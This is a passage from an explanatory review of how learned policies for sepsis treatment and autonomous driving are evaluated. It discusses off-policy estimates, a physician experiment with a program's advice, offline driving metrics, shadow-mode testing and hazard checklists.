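Effective sample sizes remain tiny. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports 2.46 out of 500 patients for a policy fitted to the doctors' own actions, and cites an earlier study with 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. The researchers also estimated the value of each treatment step by step, which does not need whole histories to match. This method still relies on guesses about treatments that doctors seldom gave, and the researchers caution that their results are not estimates of changes in mortality.

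*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) avoids weighting. It measures how closely doctors' doses agreed with a learned policy, and whether closer agreement was associated with lower mortality up to 30 days after discharge. This comparison is open to the same confounding as the AI Clinician's dose comparison. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that the lack of a standard procedure may have led to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. Their procedure aims to fix this, but they too tested it on past records, which came from a single centre.

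An existing trial of a drug may not show whether a learned policy works, because the policy may use the drug differently. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* appraises a 2025 study of a learned policy for when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor for patients in septic shock. It notes a criticism of earlier randomised trials, that doctors usually reserve such drugs for particularly sick patients and that a more individual approach might show a benefit. That criticism is a good reason to test a timing policy in a new trial, but it isn't evidence that the policy works.

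*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also tested how doctors use a program's advice. The program finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On 6,928 patients whose records had not been used to build it, its estimated result by weighted importance sampling was 2.97 points better than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61).

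The average did not show that the program was weaker in complex cases. It scored 1.43 points below the doctors where the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below them where patients had abnormal results in many organ systems. Either deficit could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain how much worse the program did in these cases than in the others.

The researchers then recruited 228 American critical-care physicians for a randomised experiment with six written cases, all complex. No patient received treatment as part of it. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand, and the table shows how often physicians picked one with the top rating:

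| Advice from the program | Best choice made | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, although a single recommendation did significantly better than options to avoid. The last column is closer to what off-policy evaluation measures, because it assumes that doctors follow the advice. But doctors who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. They did at least as well with the program's recommendation as without it, even though the program, judged on its own, looked likely to make their decisions worse.

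The result for options to avoid is relevant to dead-end discovery, which also warns doctors against treatments. When the warnings were poor, physicians chose the treatments warned against only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. A false warning can therefore steer doctors away from a good treatment. However, these warnings came from a different program, and the experts' ratings are a proxy for whether patients would have lived.

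### Offline scores for driving systems

Developers often score a driving program by comparing its steering or planned path with a recorded human driver's. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested how well such scores predict what happens when the program drives. They ran 82 versions of an imitation-trained program on 36 simulated routes and scored the driving by how much of the route the car completed, with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

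| Offline score | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Whether the action falls in the same broad band as the human's | 0.22 |
| Whether the error exceeds 10% of the human's action | 0.56 |
| Errors weighted by the program's uncertainty | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in driving scores, and a correlation of 0.69 accounts for about 48%. The first two scores looked promising in earlier research, which used simpler roads and measured only whether the car finished its route.

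Aich and colleagues give three reasons for the weak correlations. Recordings are almost entirely uneventful, so the average error is a poor measure of how the program handles the few dangerous moments. Errors of the same size can also have very different results, since drifting half a metre is far more dangerous towards an oncoming lorry than towards an empty verge. Finally, the human is driving in the recording, so the program's mistakes never lead it into a worse situation.

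Their own score addresses the first problem. They ran each program several times with random parts of its network switched off, and gave more weight to errors where its answers varied most. This helps find situations where a program is uncertain, but not those where it gives much the same wrong answer on every run.

The test was also fairly easy, because the 82 versions included partly trained programs and some that the researchers had deliberately disrupted. Telling a bad program from a good one is easier than ranking two good ones. A real-world check used only small vehicles, and on its longer routes an ordinary error score predicted the driving score better than the new score did. Even a perfect correlation would only rank the programs. Establishing an upper limit on their rate of fatal crashes would still take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

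### Tests short of a full trial

A full trial of a sepsis policy would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15%. Researchers can run several cheaper tests first.

In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, a program receives current data and records what it would do, while people make every decision. According to a copy of a trial registration on the website Syfrah, researchers tested the AI Clinician this way by showing its output to off-duty intensive-care doctors. They then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British units. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), another copy of the registration, lists a target of 64 participants and an unknown study status. Even if the study went ahead, 64 participants would be far too few to show an effect on deaths.

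Silent running can reveal practical faults, such as a program that depends on laboratory results before they are available. It doesn't show the consequences of the program's own decisions. A driving program that steered 10 centimetres too far left every second would look nearly perfect, because the human would keep the car in the middle of the lane. If the program were driving, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. Silent running also produces another log of human decisions, with the same shortage of matching histories.

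Testing on hospitals or cities that supplied no training data can show whether a program has learned local habits that don't apply elsewhere, but it misses errors that all the places share. If doctors everywhere act on signs they don't chart, the same confounding will appear in all 128 hospitals. Testing in a new city can show that a driving program has memorised its home streets, but a few weeks of recordings there will probably contain no fatal crash.

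Researchers can also check recommendations against a list of actions that experts know to be dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, using four hazards in sepsis treatment. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors made for three of the hazards, and the difference for the other was not statistically significant. This check needs no estimate of how patients would have fared under the recommended treatment, but it misses any danger the experts left off the list. If it looks at one decision at a time, it can also miss harm that accumulates. For example, a litre of fluid might pass the check at each of twelve successive decisions, even though the patient would receive twelve litres in two days.
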